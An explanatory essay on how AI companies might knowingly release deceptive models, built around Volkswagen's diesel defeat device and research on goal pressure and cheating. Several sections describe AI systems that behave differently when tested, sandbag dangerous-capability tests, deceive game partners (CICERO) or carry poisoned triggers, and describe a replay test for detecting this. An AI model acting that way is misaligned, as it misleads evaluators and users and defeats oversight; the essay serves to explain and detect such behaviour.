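# How AI Developers Might Knowingly Ship Deceptive Systems: Lessons from Corporate Fraud

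## What it means to ship deceptive behavior knowingly

A company ships deceptive behavior knowingly when it releases a product that misleads people about what the product does, and the people who approve the release know this or have deliberately avoided finding out. In the best-known modern example, Volkswagen admitted selling diesel cars whose software recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test ran. Buyers and regulators also judge artificial intelligence (AI) products largely by test results, and some AI systems behave differently when they are being tested. No court has yet documented an AI company's decision to release such a system the way courts have documented Volkswagen's. Corporate fraud cases are therefore the closest available record of how people inside a company come to make that choice.

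### How developers build and release a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Developers build one in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They first collect and clean a huge body of writing. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, staff refine the model with examples from a chosen field, rewards for good answers and penalties for bad ones. They typically alternate between post-training and testing until the scores meet their specification. Engineers then add a chat interface, filters and other software. The company releases the product to its own staff or to the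 public, monitors its performance and keeps updating it.

No one writes a language model's behavior line by line. Programmers write ordinary software as instructions that a colleague can read, but a language model's behavior comes from weights set by training, and developers find out what the model does mostly by running it. They therefore have to learn from testing much of what they could otherwise learn by reading code. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that all such testing assumes that behavior during a test is informative about behavior in use.

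### Deceptive behavior, engineered and emergent

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines it as actions or outputs that reliably mislead other parties. Both definitions require a pattern, so a single wrong answer does not qualify. Park and colleagues also leave open whether an AI system has beliefs or intentions, and judge it by what it does.

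Deceptive system behavior here means behavior that leads users, testers or regulators to believe something false about what the product does. A chatbot that tells everyone that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is making a factual error, which doesn't by itself meet this definition. It would if the chatbot answered such questions correctly only when someone was grading it, because that would mislead people about how accurate it is.

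Deceptive behavior is engineered when people put it in on purpose, and emergent when it arises from training without anyone intending it. One engineered example is the software on some smartphones that raises their performance during common benchmarks. Kovařík and colleagues also describe emergent cases. In one, researchers used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand only appeared to the raters to be grasping it. In another, researchers tried to weed out fast-replicating digital organisms by measuring replication during particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast everywhere else.

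A developer's good intentions do not rule this out. Meta built CICERO, a system for the board game *Diplomacy*, to be "largely honest and helpful" to the people it played with. In the game transcripts, Park and colleagues found that CICERO had agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised to protect England.

Some language models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara (2026) gathered thirty documented cases of behavior that changes under test and classed nineteen as emergent. That count doesn't show how common emergence is, because Ferrara picked the cases to fill a grid with at most two per cell. Some of the leading demonstrations are also sensitive to how researchers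 worded their prompts, as Ferrara concedes. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a developer can end up with a model that behaves better under test without anyone having decided that it should.

### Ferrara's test for a defeat device

A defeat device is a part or learned behavior that detects a test and makes the product look better there than in ordinary use. Ferrara took the term from vehicle-emissions law and defined it with three conditions that an outsider can check from a model's inputs and outputs. Here, *M* is the model, π is some measurable property of the input, such as exam-style formatting, and φ is the score on whatever the test officially measures.

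- The discriminator: π occurs at different rates in tests and in real use, so that it can serve as a sign of which is which. In symbols, $P_{\text{eval}}(\pi) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$.
- The concealed swap: the model's outputs differ systematically depending on whether π is present, $M(\cdot \mid \pi = 1) \neq M(\cdot \mid \pi = 0)$, and neither the model nor its operator has declared π as a trigger.
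- The gap: the average score under test exceeds the average score in use by at least some positive amount Δ.

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{eval}}[\varphi(M)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}[\varphi(M)] \geq \Delta > 0$$

"Better" means better by the test's criteria for passing. A model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous chemistry skills gives worse answers but is cleared for release, and Ferrara counts that as a defeat device. A filter that openly refuses a suspicious request does not count, because it conceals nothing.

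Suppose a model makes false claims in 2% of test conversations and 11% of real ones. If φ is the share of conversations free of false claims, the gap is 0.98 − 0.89 = 0.09, or nine percentage points, which satisfies the gap condition. But we can't tell from the gap alone whether the company has a defeat device or a bad test.

A bad test could make the rate of false claims look lower than it is in real use, even if the model treats each question identically in both places. Suppose a model makes false claims in 1% of conversations about everyday facts and 21% of conversations about obscure ones. If obscure topics make up 5% of the test and half of real use, the average rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2% in the test and 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 21% = 11% in use. The rates differ because the people who wrote the test chose easier questions than customers ask.

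Suppose instead that the team takes 1,000 real conversations, 110 of which contain false claims, and replays the requests in the exam-style layout of the test suite. The number with false claims drops to about 20. When the team strips that layout from the test questions, the error rate rises from 2% to about 11%. The team has changed only the sign that a test is under way, not the questions or their difficulty. If the company has told nobody about the switch in behavior, all three conditions hold and this is a defeat device.

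The replay matters more than Ferrara's formula suggests. In the bad-test version, obscure questions are more common in real use than in the test, the model's answers vary with obscurity, which is measurable, and nobody has declared obscurity as a trigger. Read literally, the formula would include this case, although Ferrara explicitly excludes a mere shift in the mix of inputs. The replay rules it out by holding the task fixed and varying one cue at a time. Ferrara proposes such a procedure for five kinds of cue, including the format of the prompt, the apparent identity of the user and signs of monitoring. Nobody had validated it when the paper appeared, and it would miss a model that responds to a cue outside the five. Ferrara also sets no value for Δ, so if a replay moved the error rate from 11% to 9%, people could dispute whether the change was large enough to count.

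Vehicle regulators have a broader definition. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a defeat device is an auxiliary emission control device that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet, with listed exceptions such as protecting the vehicle against damage or accident. The definition does not require intent or that the device recognize a test. European law is similar on this point. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2022 that software which weakens emission control at normal temperatures for most of the year is a prohibited device (*Approved environmental associations must be able to bring legal proceedings*, 2022). Volkswagen had responded to a similar ruling in July of that year by saying the court's criteria confirmed its legal position. The company told Insurance Journal (2022) that the temperature window in its cars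 began at 10°C, not 15°C, and that exhaust recirculation stayed fully active even below that. The dispute was about how the emission controls worked in cold weather, and did not require proof of what the engineers intended.

US regulators can also run the equivalent of the replay. For heavy-duty vehicles, the eCFR's *Prohibition of defeat devices* lets them test under ordinary driving conditions. It also requires the manufacturer of a suspect design to show that the design contains no strategy for weakening emission controls outside the official test.

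### Three ways a team can know

Ferrara deliberately leaves intent out so that one test covers both engineered and emergent devices. That suits someone who wants to find the behavior, but it isn't enough to establish fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) explains that established legal practice in the United States requires misrepresentation, materiality (the falsehood mattered) and intent. A claim that a company knowingly shipped a deceptive system therefore also needs an account of who knew what. There are three ways to know, and the invented model can illustrate each.

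A team may know that its model is deceptive because the team trained it to deceive. For example, two engineers might add training examples in which the model checks its facts when a prompt is formatted like an exam and skips the check otherwise.

Or the team may have found the deception and kept it. Nobody planned the switch, but a tester runs the replay, sees the error rate jump from 2% to 11%, and writes a memo. The release manager reads the memo and still approves the launch with "2%" in the sales material. This is a knowing release even though the deception was emergent. The combination deserves particular attention in AI because it doesn't require anyone to design a fraud, only to see the test result and ship the system anyway.

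Finally, the team may have avoided finding out. Suppose the tester suspects a switch and asks for an afternoon to run the replay. The manager suspects it too, but postpones the replay until after the launch because a written result would have to go to customers. US criminal law can treat this kind of avoidance, called willful blindness, as knowledge. The manager must have suspected the switch for this to apply, because a manager who never considered the possibility may be careless but has not deliberately avoided finding out.

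Prosecutors used a very similar list against Volkswagen. The sentencing calculation in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* adds five points because a senior person "participated in, condoned, or was willfully ignorant of the offense". Volkswagen neither adopted nor contested that calculation.

The team that wrote too many easy questions made an honest error. It believed its 2% figure, had no particular reason to doubt it, and corrected it when customer conversations showed otherwise. A model can also deceive customers without anyone at the company knowing. The team might have run the replay with the exam layout, found no change, and released the model, which was in fact responding to something else, such as the absence of typing mistakes in test questions. Customers would be misled, but no person would have lied to them. An outsider could also have engineered the switch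 without the company's knowledge, since attackers can plant hidden triggers by tampering with training data, as Gipiškis and colleagues note.

A developer that unknowingly releases a deceptive system may later be selling it knowingly, because developers monitor and update their products after release and keep deciding whether to go on selling them. If a company releases the system in March without knowing about the typing-mistake cue, but continues to advertise 2% after its tester discovers the cue in June, it is then shipping deceptive behavior knowingly.

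Strictly, a release is knowing if the people who approved it knew in one of the three ways. But a company can be guilty of what its engineers did even if a particular executive was unaware of it. In its plea, Volkswagen accepted responsibility under US law for the acts of its employees.

### Fraud records as evidence

Outsiders rarely learn who knew what at an AI company. Public knowledge of how developers build, evaluate and deploy the most advanced models is limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, especially for models that companies use only internally. Criminal cases reveal more about what people inside a company knew. Volkswagen's investigation for the prosecutors included interviews with hundreds of witnesses, and the company used forensic methods to recover large portions of the documents that some employees had destroyed. It then admitted that the statement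 of facts attached to its plea was "true and correct" and promised not to contradict it in any proceeding.

Such a statement is still part of a bargain. Volkswagen's fine was set about 20% below the bottom of the fine range because it cooperated, and prosecutors agreed not to bring further charges against the company over the same conduct. The agreement did not protect individuals. Employees who appear in the company's account did not sign it and may dispute it, so a corporate admission does not settle any person's guilt.

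A more serious problem is that the files contain only the cases that somebody caught. Dyck and colleagues estimated how many frauds go undetected by studying the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Roughly a fifth of large US public companies had been its clients. They all had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers searched among them for the next scandal. If those clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies (earlier research and the economists' own checks support this), the extra frauds that surfaced among them indicate how many stay hidden in normal times. The best estimate is that about one fraud in three comes to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The true share could be lower, since some frauds will have gone undetected even under that scrutiny.

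The figure does not apply directly to rigged products. Dyck and colleagues studied misleading financial reports and statements to investors, and their fraud cases were allegations that companies settled out of court, so no judge ruled on intent. But there is no obvious reason to think deceptive products are discovered more reliably, and the ones that are discovered may be unusual. A cheat that outsiders can measure with their own instruments is probably easier to catch than one that only the manufacturer's data would reveal.

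Case records also leave out companies that faced the same pressure and did not cheat. If an engineer objected and a manager cancelled the launch, there was no crime and so no court file. The records can therefore show that an impossible deadline came before a fraud, but not how often impossible deadlines lead to fraud, because nobody has counted those that ended in a delay or an honest failure.

Hindsight can also distort how an investigator reads the evidence. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick forty emails out of a hundred thousand and put them in order, and they will look like a plan. The people who received those emails read them among all the others, often without knowing which problem would matter. Someone who wrote "let's sort this out after launch" may have been hiding a fraud or may have had six other things to fix that week. To tell which, the investigator needs to know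 what the writer had already seen when they wrote it.

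## Volkswagen: from an unreachable target to a cheating device

The Volkswagen case offers unusually good evidence of what people knew when they made their decisions. In a 2017 statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, the company admitted that engineers explained the cheating software to their superiors several times between 2006 and 2013, and that the superiors approved it or helped to hide it. The statement identifies these people only by letter and job description. The Department's *Second Superseding Indictment* names six managers and employees and quotes some of their emails, but anything in it that the company did not admit is an allegation.

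### A diesel engine for American buyers

In 2005 Volkswagen had nearly 19% of the car market in Western Europe and about 2% in the United States, according to *Hoaxwagen*, a March 2016 Fortune investigation. The chief executive at the time, Bernd Pischetsrieder, thought a quick, affordable and environmentally respectable diesel could raise the US share. Volkswagen later admitted that selling diesels in the US was "an important strategic goal". But new US rules allowed only 44 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (gases that contribute to smog) per kilometer, about a quarter of the 180 that Europe would allow from 2009.

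*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that every method of removing these gases from diesel exhaust has a drawback. Engineers can feed exhaust back into the engine, but that produces more soot. They can fit a catalyst that traps the gases, but it fills up within 30 to 300 seconds, and the engine must then run on a richer fuel mixture for a few seconds to clear it. That uses more fuel and makes more soot, which wears out the soot filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. Engineers can instead spray a urea solution into the exhaust, which works better but needs more equipment and a tank that someone has to refill.

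In 2006 the supervisors of the US project realized that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the new limit and attract enough American customers. This left open the possibility that some diesel could meet the limit. Fortune reports that DaimlerChrysler was already marketing cars with a urea system and that Volkswagen had licensed the technology. Volkswagen had abandoned the deal by August 2007. Its reasons remain unclear, though some accounts suggest that it wanted its own system. It could also have launched later, sold a less fuel-efficient or more expensive car, or stayed out of the market.

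An insider told Volkswagen's lawyers that it was not "acceptable to admit anything is impossible" at the company, and that the engine developers felt safe because no test at the time could detect the deception. Fortune took this from a German newspaper, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, so it is a third-hand account from one anonymous person. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the engineers did tell their supervisors that the engine could not pass honestly. If the insider is right, it was someone above the engineers who first kept quiet about the problem.

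### Audi's software and the engineers who objected

The team borrowed its solution from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary that already had software with one mode for emissions tests and another for the road. New York State alleged in a lawsuit that this software dated back to 1999 (Fortune, 2016). Audi's engineers had found a way to quiet the clatter of a large diesel at start-up, but it pushed emissions over the European limit, so they allegedly added software to hide the excess and called it the "acoustic function". Massachusetts and Maryland also sued. Volkswagen replied that the states' allegations were "essentially not new" and that it was already addressing them with the authorities (Klepper, 2016, *NY, Massachusetts, Maryland sue VW over emissions cheating*). In its plea, the company admitted borrowing the concept from Audi but made no admission about the alleged 1999 origin.

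On May 17, 2006, a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues in the engine development department by email that the Audi function was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning it served to recognize and defeat the official test. The engineer wrote that in this form it could "absolutely not be used" in the American car. A supervisor in the department nevertheless authorized engineers to develop the car with it. That autumn, lower-level engineers objected, with the support of their own supervisors, and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, whom they briefed in November on what the software did and why. The head decided to continue with the device and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

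Anyone who gives that instruction understands that there is something to catch. So by the end of 2006, the engineers, several supervisors above them and the most senior person in the department all knew about the deception. The engineers had objected clearly and early, and their objection had reached someone with the power to stop the project. But that person was also responsible for delivering the engine. The statement of facts does not mention anyone taking the objection to a company lawyer, a board member or a regulator, though it does not claim to be complete.

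### How the software recognized a test

Regulators test a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a set schedule of speeds. The main US schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Regulators publish it so that any laboratory can repeat the test fairly, but this means manufacturers also know exactly what the test will look like.

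Contag and colleagues analyzed leaked technical documents and the code in the engine's control unit to work out how Volkswagen's software used the schedule. When the driver started the car, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within limits that almost any trip would satisfy, and then treated the trip as a test. From then on it compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. For each test it stored two curves, one for the least and one for the greatest distance a car on that test could have covered by any given moment.

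Suppose one pair of curves allows between 5 and 7 kilometers after ten minutes. A car that has covered 12 kilometers on a highway, or 2 kilometers in heavy traffic, cannot be following that test, so the software would rule out that test for the rest of the trip. When the software had ruled out every test on its list, it switched to the road settings and reduced the emission controls. The list grew over time from seven pairs of curves to ten. In Ferrara's terms, the discriminator was the relation between distance and time.

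The safer design for Volkswagen was to have the software assume a test until the evidence ruled one out, though this later caused trouble. If the software mistook an ordinary trip for a test, the car just ran clean for longer than necessary. Missing a real test was much worse for the company, because the car would then fail in front of a regulator.

### The decision of October 2007

Technical problems continued through 2007, and the team responsible for meeting US emissions standards disagreed about what to do. They argued about it on October 5 in what Volkswagen's plea calls a "contentious meeting". The new head of engine development, who had taken over that May, led the meeting and authorized the team to proceed, knowing that the cars would pass US tests only with the defeat device. Volkswagen had already dropped the Daimler system, so an honest course would probably have meant a delay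 or a different car. It had not yet sold any of these diesels in the US, so stopping would have meant giving up the project but would not have led to a recall or fines for cars on the road.

Six weeks later, he sent colleagues photos of himself with California's governor at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

Prosecutors at the U.S. Department of Justice allege that this man was Jens Hadler. They say that in the week after the meeting, he and others exchanged draft slides for a technical meeting of senior executives. The backup slides described the device in engineering terms, and Hadler allegedly wrote that "we shall please never present this anywhere". The alleged email would be strong evidence that its writer knew the software had to stay hidden. It would also suggest that at least some of the executives above him did not see those slides. Bloomberg Law's *Four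 Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that a German court convicted Hadler and three other former managers in May 2025.

### When the target was reachable

Audi's engineers were meanwhile developing a larger, 3.0-liter diesel for the US, and it too contained a defeat device. This engine used urea, which the software injected more sparingly on the road than during a test. Injecting as much on the road as in the test would have required either a larger urea tank, which would have taken up trunk space, or more frequent refills. Volkswagen admitted that the people involved cared about trunk space and refills because they affected sales.

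The same thing happened with the smaller engine. Fortune reports that the company has suggested its engineers saw the original device as a stopgap until better technology arrived. Volkswagen introduced urea systems in some 2.0-liter cars in the 2012 model year and kept cheating. Its chairman, Hans Dieter Pötsch, told shareholders that the company had wanted each tank of urea to last at least 16,000 kilometers, so that garages could refill it at a routine service. In 2006 the engineers had faced a real conflict between the emissions limit and what they thought customers would buy, but it's hard to call the limit unreachable here, because the honest alternative was an inconvenient car.

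Volkswagen also had to renew the lie for each model year. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies a car only after the manufacturer submits test results and describes every device that alters the emission controls, with a justification for each. Volkswagen left the defeat device out of its applications. The supervisors knew that the EPA would refuse certification if they disclosed it. Prosecutors allege that in March 2007, California officials asked Volkswagen to discuss such devices, and its employees concealed their plan to include one. The company went on certifying cars with cheating software through the 2016 model year. By the time people signed off on the later models, Volkswagen had been selling such cars for years, so telling the truth would have cost the company far more than in 2007.

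### The failures of 2012

In 2012, hardware began to fail in some customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the software was leaving these cars in test mode on ordinary roads. The company had not designed them to run in that mode for long, and the extra strain could have been damaging the exhaust system.

In July they explained this in separate meetings to the head of engine development and the supervisor responsible for quality and product safety, using a document that showed how the software worked. Both supervisors understood it, told the engineers to destroy the document, and let the sales continue. The head of engine development had joined Volkswagen only the previous October, years after the launch, so he could have reported the device as a fraud he had inherited. The quality supervisor's job included dealing with safety and quality problems in cars in production.

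The engineers then made the device more precise. Revised cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test. To improve detection, the engineers added a check on the steering wheel, which stays still on a dynamometer. In the December 2014 code that Contag and colleagues examined, the software ruled out some of the tests if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees from center for over a second.

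Some employees objected again, this time to the steering check, and asked the head of engine development for a decision. He authorized it in April 2013. Prosecutors allege that he was Heinz-Jakob Neusser, who did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. *Jail time for ex-VW managers over 'dieselgate' scandal* (Leggett, 2025) reports that Neusser was another of the four people the German court convicted and that he received a suspended sentence. Asking for a decision may have protected the engineers somewhat, but it did not help customers once he approved the check. Volkswagen put it into new cars and later added it to existing ones during maintenance, telling regulators and owners that the update would improve the cars.

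### The road tests

The people who exposed the device were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, suspected that carmakers were gaming Europe's emissions tests. It expected diesels to pollute less in the US, where enforcement was stricter, and hoped to use the comparison to press for tougher enforcement in Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

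Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five Californian routes that included highways, city streets and mountain roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it exceeded it about tenfold. (The report calls the cars Vehicles A, B and C, but WVU Today (2015) confirmed that the two high emitters were Volkswagens.)

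Both Volkswagens passed the official test in the California regulator's laboratory. The Jetta averaged 0.022 grams per kilometer, half the limit, so it emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road. The routes alone don't seem to explain this, because the team drove the BMW on the same routes and it mostly stayed within the limit. Engine temperature doesn't seem to explain it either, because the official test includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions, while the team began its road tests with warm engines.

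Still, Thompson and colleagues tested only one car of each type and confined their conclusions to those three vehicles. They found no fault codes, but Thompson told Fortune that there could have been "reasonable explanations", such as a malfunction.

The California Air Resources Board, the state's emissions regulator, supplied the missing evidence. Its engineers eventually altered the laboratory test so that Volkswagen's software would no longer recognize it, and emissions jumped. The altered test was effectively the same as the replay described earlier for a language model.

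EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 US cars had defeat devices. It says the 2.0-liter cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides and the 3.0-liter cars up to nine times. Volkswagen's plea gives both 35 times and 40 times for the 2.0-liter cars.

### Eighteen months of false explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the road tests in March 2014, and engineers set up a task force to prepare answers for the regulators. On April 28, task force members told the quality supervisor what the company might have to pay for each car if regulators discovered the device. The supervisors of development, engine development and quality decided to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate.

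Volkswagen could still have disclosed the cheating, but doing so had become very expensive. U.S. Justice Department prosecutors allege that the quality supervisor sent an executive a memo in May warning that the authorities would probably look for a defeat device and that even new software could not make the cars fully compliant. If so, the company had no cheap repair to offer along with a confession.

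On October 1, employees told the California regulator that driving patterns and technical issues explained the discrepancy, though they knew this was false. Fortune reports that in December Volkswagen offered to correct the emissions with a software update during a recall it had already planned. The regulator retested the cars after the recall and found only a slight improvement.

In July 2015 the regulators threatened to refuse certification for Volkswagen's 2016 models. The company had been able to sell cars while it answered their questions, but now it needed a credible answer before it could sell the new ones. Two employees met a California official on August 5 and still did not mention the device. On August 18 supervisors approved a script for the next day's meeting that would have kept it hidden. Prosecutors allege that a day earlier one manager had written to another that a certain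 employee should stay away "so he would not have to consciously lie".

At the meeting on August 19, one employee ignored the instructions and told the regulators that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer than on the road. On September 3 the head of the brand's engine development formally admitted to the device but gave the false impression that he had only just learned of it. The EPA made the matter public on September 18. In early November Volkswagen denied that the 3.0-liter engines contained any forbidden software, but later that month Audi conceded that those engines had a defeat device too.

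Between the first disclosure and the public announcement, Volkswagen's lawyers in the US prepared a legal hold, an order to preserve relevant documents. A company lawyer in Germany told engineers that the hold was imminent and that they should check what documents they had. Several took this as advice to delete the documents before the hold arrived. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, and some also asked an outside engineering firm to delete its copies. One supervisor got a hard drive containing supervisors' emails from a colleague's office and later asked his assistant to throw it away.

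In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements. It would pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The minimum fine under the sentencing guidelines was about $17.1 billion. Prosecutors applied a discount for cooperation, then credited the company with the roughly $11 billion it had already committed to customers and a pollution fund. That credit accounts for most of the difference between the guidelines minimum and the criminal fine. Volkswagen also accepted three years' probation and an independent monitor. By the time of the plea, the company had dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three others.

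### "A couple of software engineers"

Volkswagen at first blamed very few people. Michael Horn, the head of its US business, spoke of "a couple of software engineers", according to BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*. Ewing and Tabuchi (2016) report that the company maintained that only a small group was involved and that top management had not known of the software. In January 2016 its new chief executive, Matthias Müller, told National Public Radio, "We didn't lie. We didn't understand the question first."

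A year later the company's own plea contradicted much of this. Volkswagen admitted that six supervisors had known of the cheating and helped to conceal it, including four who had led the brand's engine development at different times. Audi's engineers had built their own device for the larger engine. Employees had understood the regulators' questions well enough to prepare false answers. The "rogue engineers" account seems wrong about the engineers, because several of them had objected and they went ahead with their superiors' authorization.

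The plea does not establish that the company's top executives knew. It describes a July 27, 2015 briefing of "supervisors" about the trouble with the American regulators, and it defines "supervisors" as senior employees below Volkswagen's Management Board, unless it says otherwise. The indictment instead describes the audience as "executive management". The BBC reports that the FBI went further, citing cooperating witnesses to claim that executive management authorized continued concealment. Volkswagen has not admitted that, and no court had tested the claim when the plea was announced.

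New York's attorney general said it "was clear" that Müller, Volkswagen's CEO at the time of the state's lawsuit, knew about emissions issues in July 2006, according to Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen CEO knew of emissions trouble 10 years ago, prosecutor says* (2016). Ewing and Tabuchi report that the lawsuits alleged he knew of a decision not to fit Audis with equipment they needed to meet US standards. Even if this is true, he could have known that the cars lacked the equipment without knowing that software would hide this.

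The evidence about Martin Winterkorn, chief executive from 2007 until the scandal broke, is similarly incomplete. Volkswagen acknowledged that his weekend mail in May 2014 included a memo about the road tests, but said there was no record of "whether and to what extent" he took notice of it. Winterkorn denied any personal knowledge of wrongdoing. His conduct could count as willful blindness if he read the memo and suspected a defeat device.

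## Why pressure to meet targets leads people to cheat

Volkswagen's engineers told their supervisors that they could not honestly build the diesel the company wanted, and then built one that relied on deception. Plenty of people who miss a target admit it, and whether they do probably depends a lot on what happens to them afterwards. Target pressure here means pressure to reach a goal when managers punish failure and staff cannot safely question whether the goal is feasible. Criminologists have three main explanations of how such pressure could lead to a first act of deception, and these explanations lead to different predictions.

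### Strain, learning and the fraud triangle

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1938 that American society taught nearly everyone to want success but gave many people no legitimate way to achieve it, and that some of them would break the rules to get it. Merton was mainly explaining crime among the poor, but later criminologists, including Nikos Passas in 1990, applied this "strain theory" to companies, which can lack honest ways to grow even when they are rich. The theory predicts that cheating should rise as a target becomes too hard to meet honestly and fall when someone lowers the target. It doesn't predict who will cheat, and Merton expected other people to respond differently, for example by giving up on the goal but still following the rules.

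Edwin Sutherland, who introduced the term "white-collar crime" in 1939, thought that people learn crime from those they work with. They pick up both the techniques and attitudes that make them seem acceptable, and they offend when those attitudes outweigh the law-abiding ones they have also learned. If this theory of "differential association" is right, cheating should cluster in particular offices and follow people who change jobs to their new workplaces, even where the targets are modest. The theory has more trouble explaining the first offender, such as whoever at Audi thought of the software that Volkswagen's team later borrowed.

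Sutherland's student Donald Cressey interviewed imprisoned embezzlers for his 1953 book *Other People's Money*. He concluded that each had a financial problem they felt unable to share, saw that they could solve it secretly by abusing a position of trust, and found a way to describe the theft that let them still think of themselves as honest. Later writers on auditing simplified this into the "fraud triangle" of pressure, opportunity and rationalization. A strict reading of the triangle implies that removing any one of the three will prevent the fraud.

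Critics object that the triangle can explain almost any case after the fact. Once a fraud has happened, there must have been an opportunity, and an investigator can nearly always find some pressure and some excuse. Cressey also interviewed only convicts, with no honest bookkeepers for comparison. His original version can at least be disproved, because it requires the offender to have a problem they can't share. Volkswagen's engineers shared their problem with several levels of management and had permission to cheat. Cressey was explaining theft from an employer, so his account may not fit people who cheat on an employer's behalf.

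### An experiment with seven letters

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested whether a goal can make people lie even when nobody will punish them for missing it. In each of seven rounds, they gave 154 undergraduates a new set of seven letters and one minute to make as many words as possible. They told 57 students to do their best, gave 44 a goal of nine words per round, and gave the other 53 the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they met it. The goal was difficult, as nine words was the 90th percentile in a pilot with 70 other people.

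The researchers then left the room while the students checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to show whether they had made nine valid words. Students in the paid group took their own earnings from an envelope, and everyone put their workbook and answer sheet into separate sealed boxes. It looked impossible to catch anyone, but a final round had used different letters for each student, so the researchers could match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning anybody's name.

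| | Do your best | Goal, unpaid | Goal, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Eight-word rounds claimed as nine or more | 4 of 27 (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |
| Students who made nine words, average per round | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Students who claimed to, average per round | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |

Students with a goal lied most when they narrowly missed it. Those who sometimes lied and sometimes told the truth averaged about 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds they reported honestly. Some of the false reports could be honest mistakes, since a student with eight valid words has to overlook only one misspelling to believe they have nine, while a student with five has to overlook four. But the do-your-best group had no reason to lie about reaching nine words, so its 15% rate roughly shows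 how often honest mistakes happen. The rates in the other two groups were more than twice and more than three times as high.

The evidence that unpaid goals increase lying is weaker than the evidence for paid goals. The difference between 10.5% and 22.7% had a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 cutoff, but Schweitzer and colleagues used a one-sided test, which detects only a difference in the predicted direction. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.10. The paid group differs clearly from the do-your-best group on either test, though the study did not show that money added to the effect of the goal. Most students never lied, and only one took a dollar without first claiming to have earned it.

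### Later experiments

None of the later studies described here repeated this design exactly, and their results are mixed. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* proposed that pursuing one high goal after another wears down people's self-control. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* reports that the paper's experiment had 159 undergraduates working for money, and that high goals produced more cheaters, an effect that grew with each consecutive goal.

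Keith (2018), in *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior*, tried to replicate and extend an American experiment of this kind. She gave 101 people do-your-best goals, constantly high goals or rising goals for five rounds of a search task. She did not find the expected effect on cheating, although people with rising goals thought their goals the least fair and felt the least committed to them. With roughly 34 people for each type of goal, her study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the 2004 experiment, so it is only weak evidence against such an effect.

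Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the person and the circumstances. Niven and Healy (2015), in *Susceptibility to the 'dark side' of goal-setting*, gave employed people an anagram task. A specific goal made participants more likely to overstate their results only if they already tended to find moral justifications for their behavior. But when the same participants considered a hypothetical dilemma, those with a specific goal were more likely to recommend unethical methods. Nishioka, in *Goal-setting and unethical behavior*, found some evidence that a near miss tempts people to cheat mainly when their progress has been steady or speeding up. The basic effect is probably real, but its size remains uncertain.

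### The argument over "Goals Gone Wild"

Managers set goals because goals often work. By 1990 the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham had reviewed nearly 400 studies of goal setting, most of them about its benefits. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argued that managers had overused goal setting, and that goals cause harm through the same features that make them effective, which are that they are specific and challenging.

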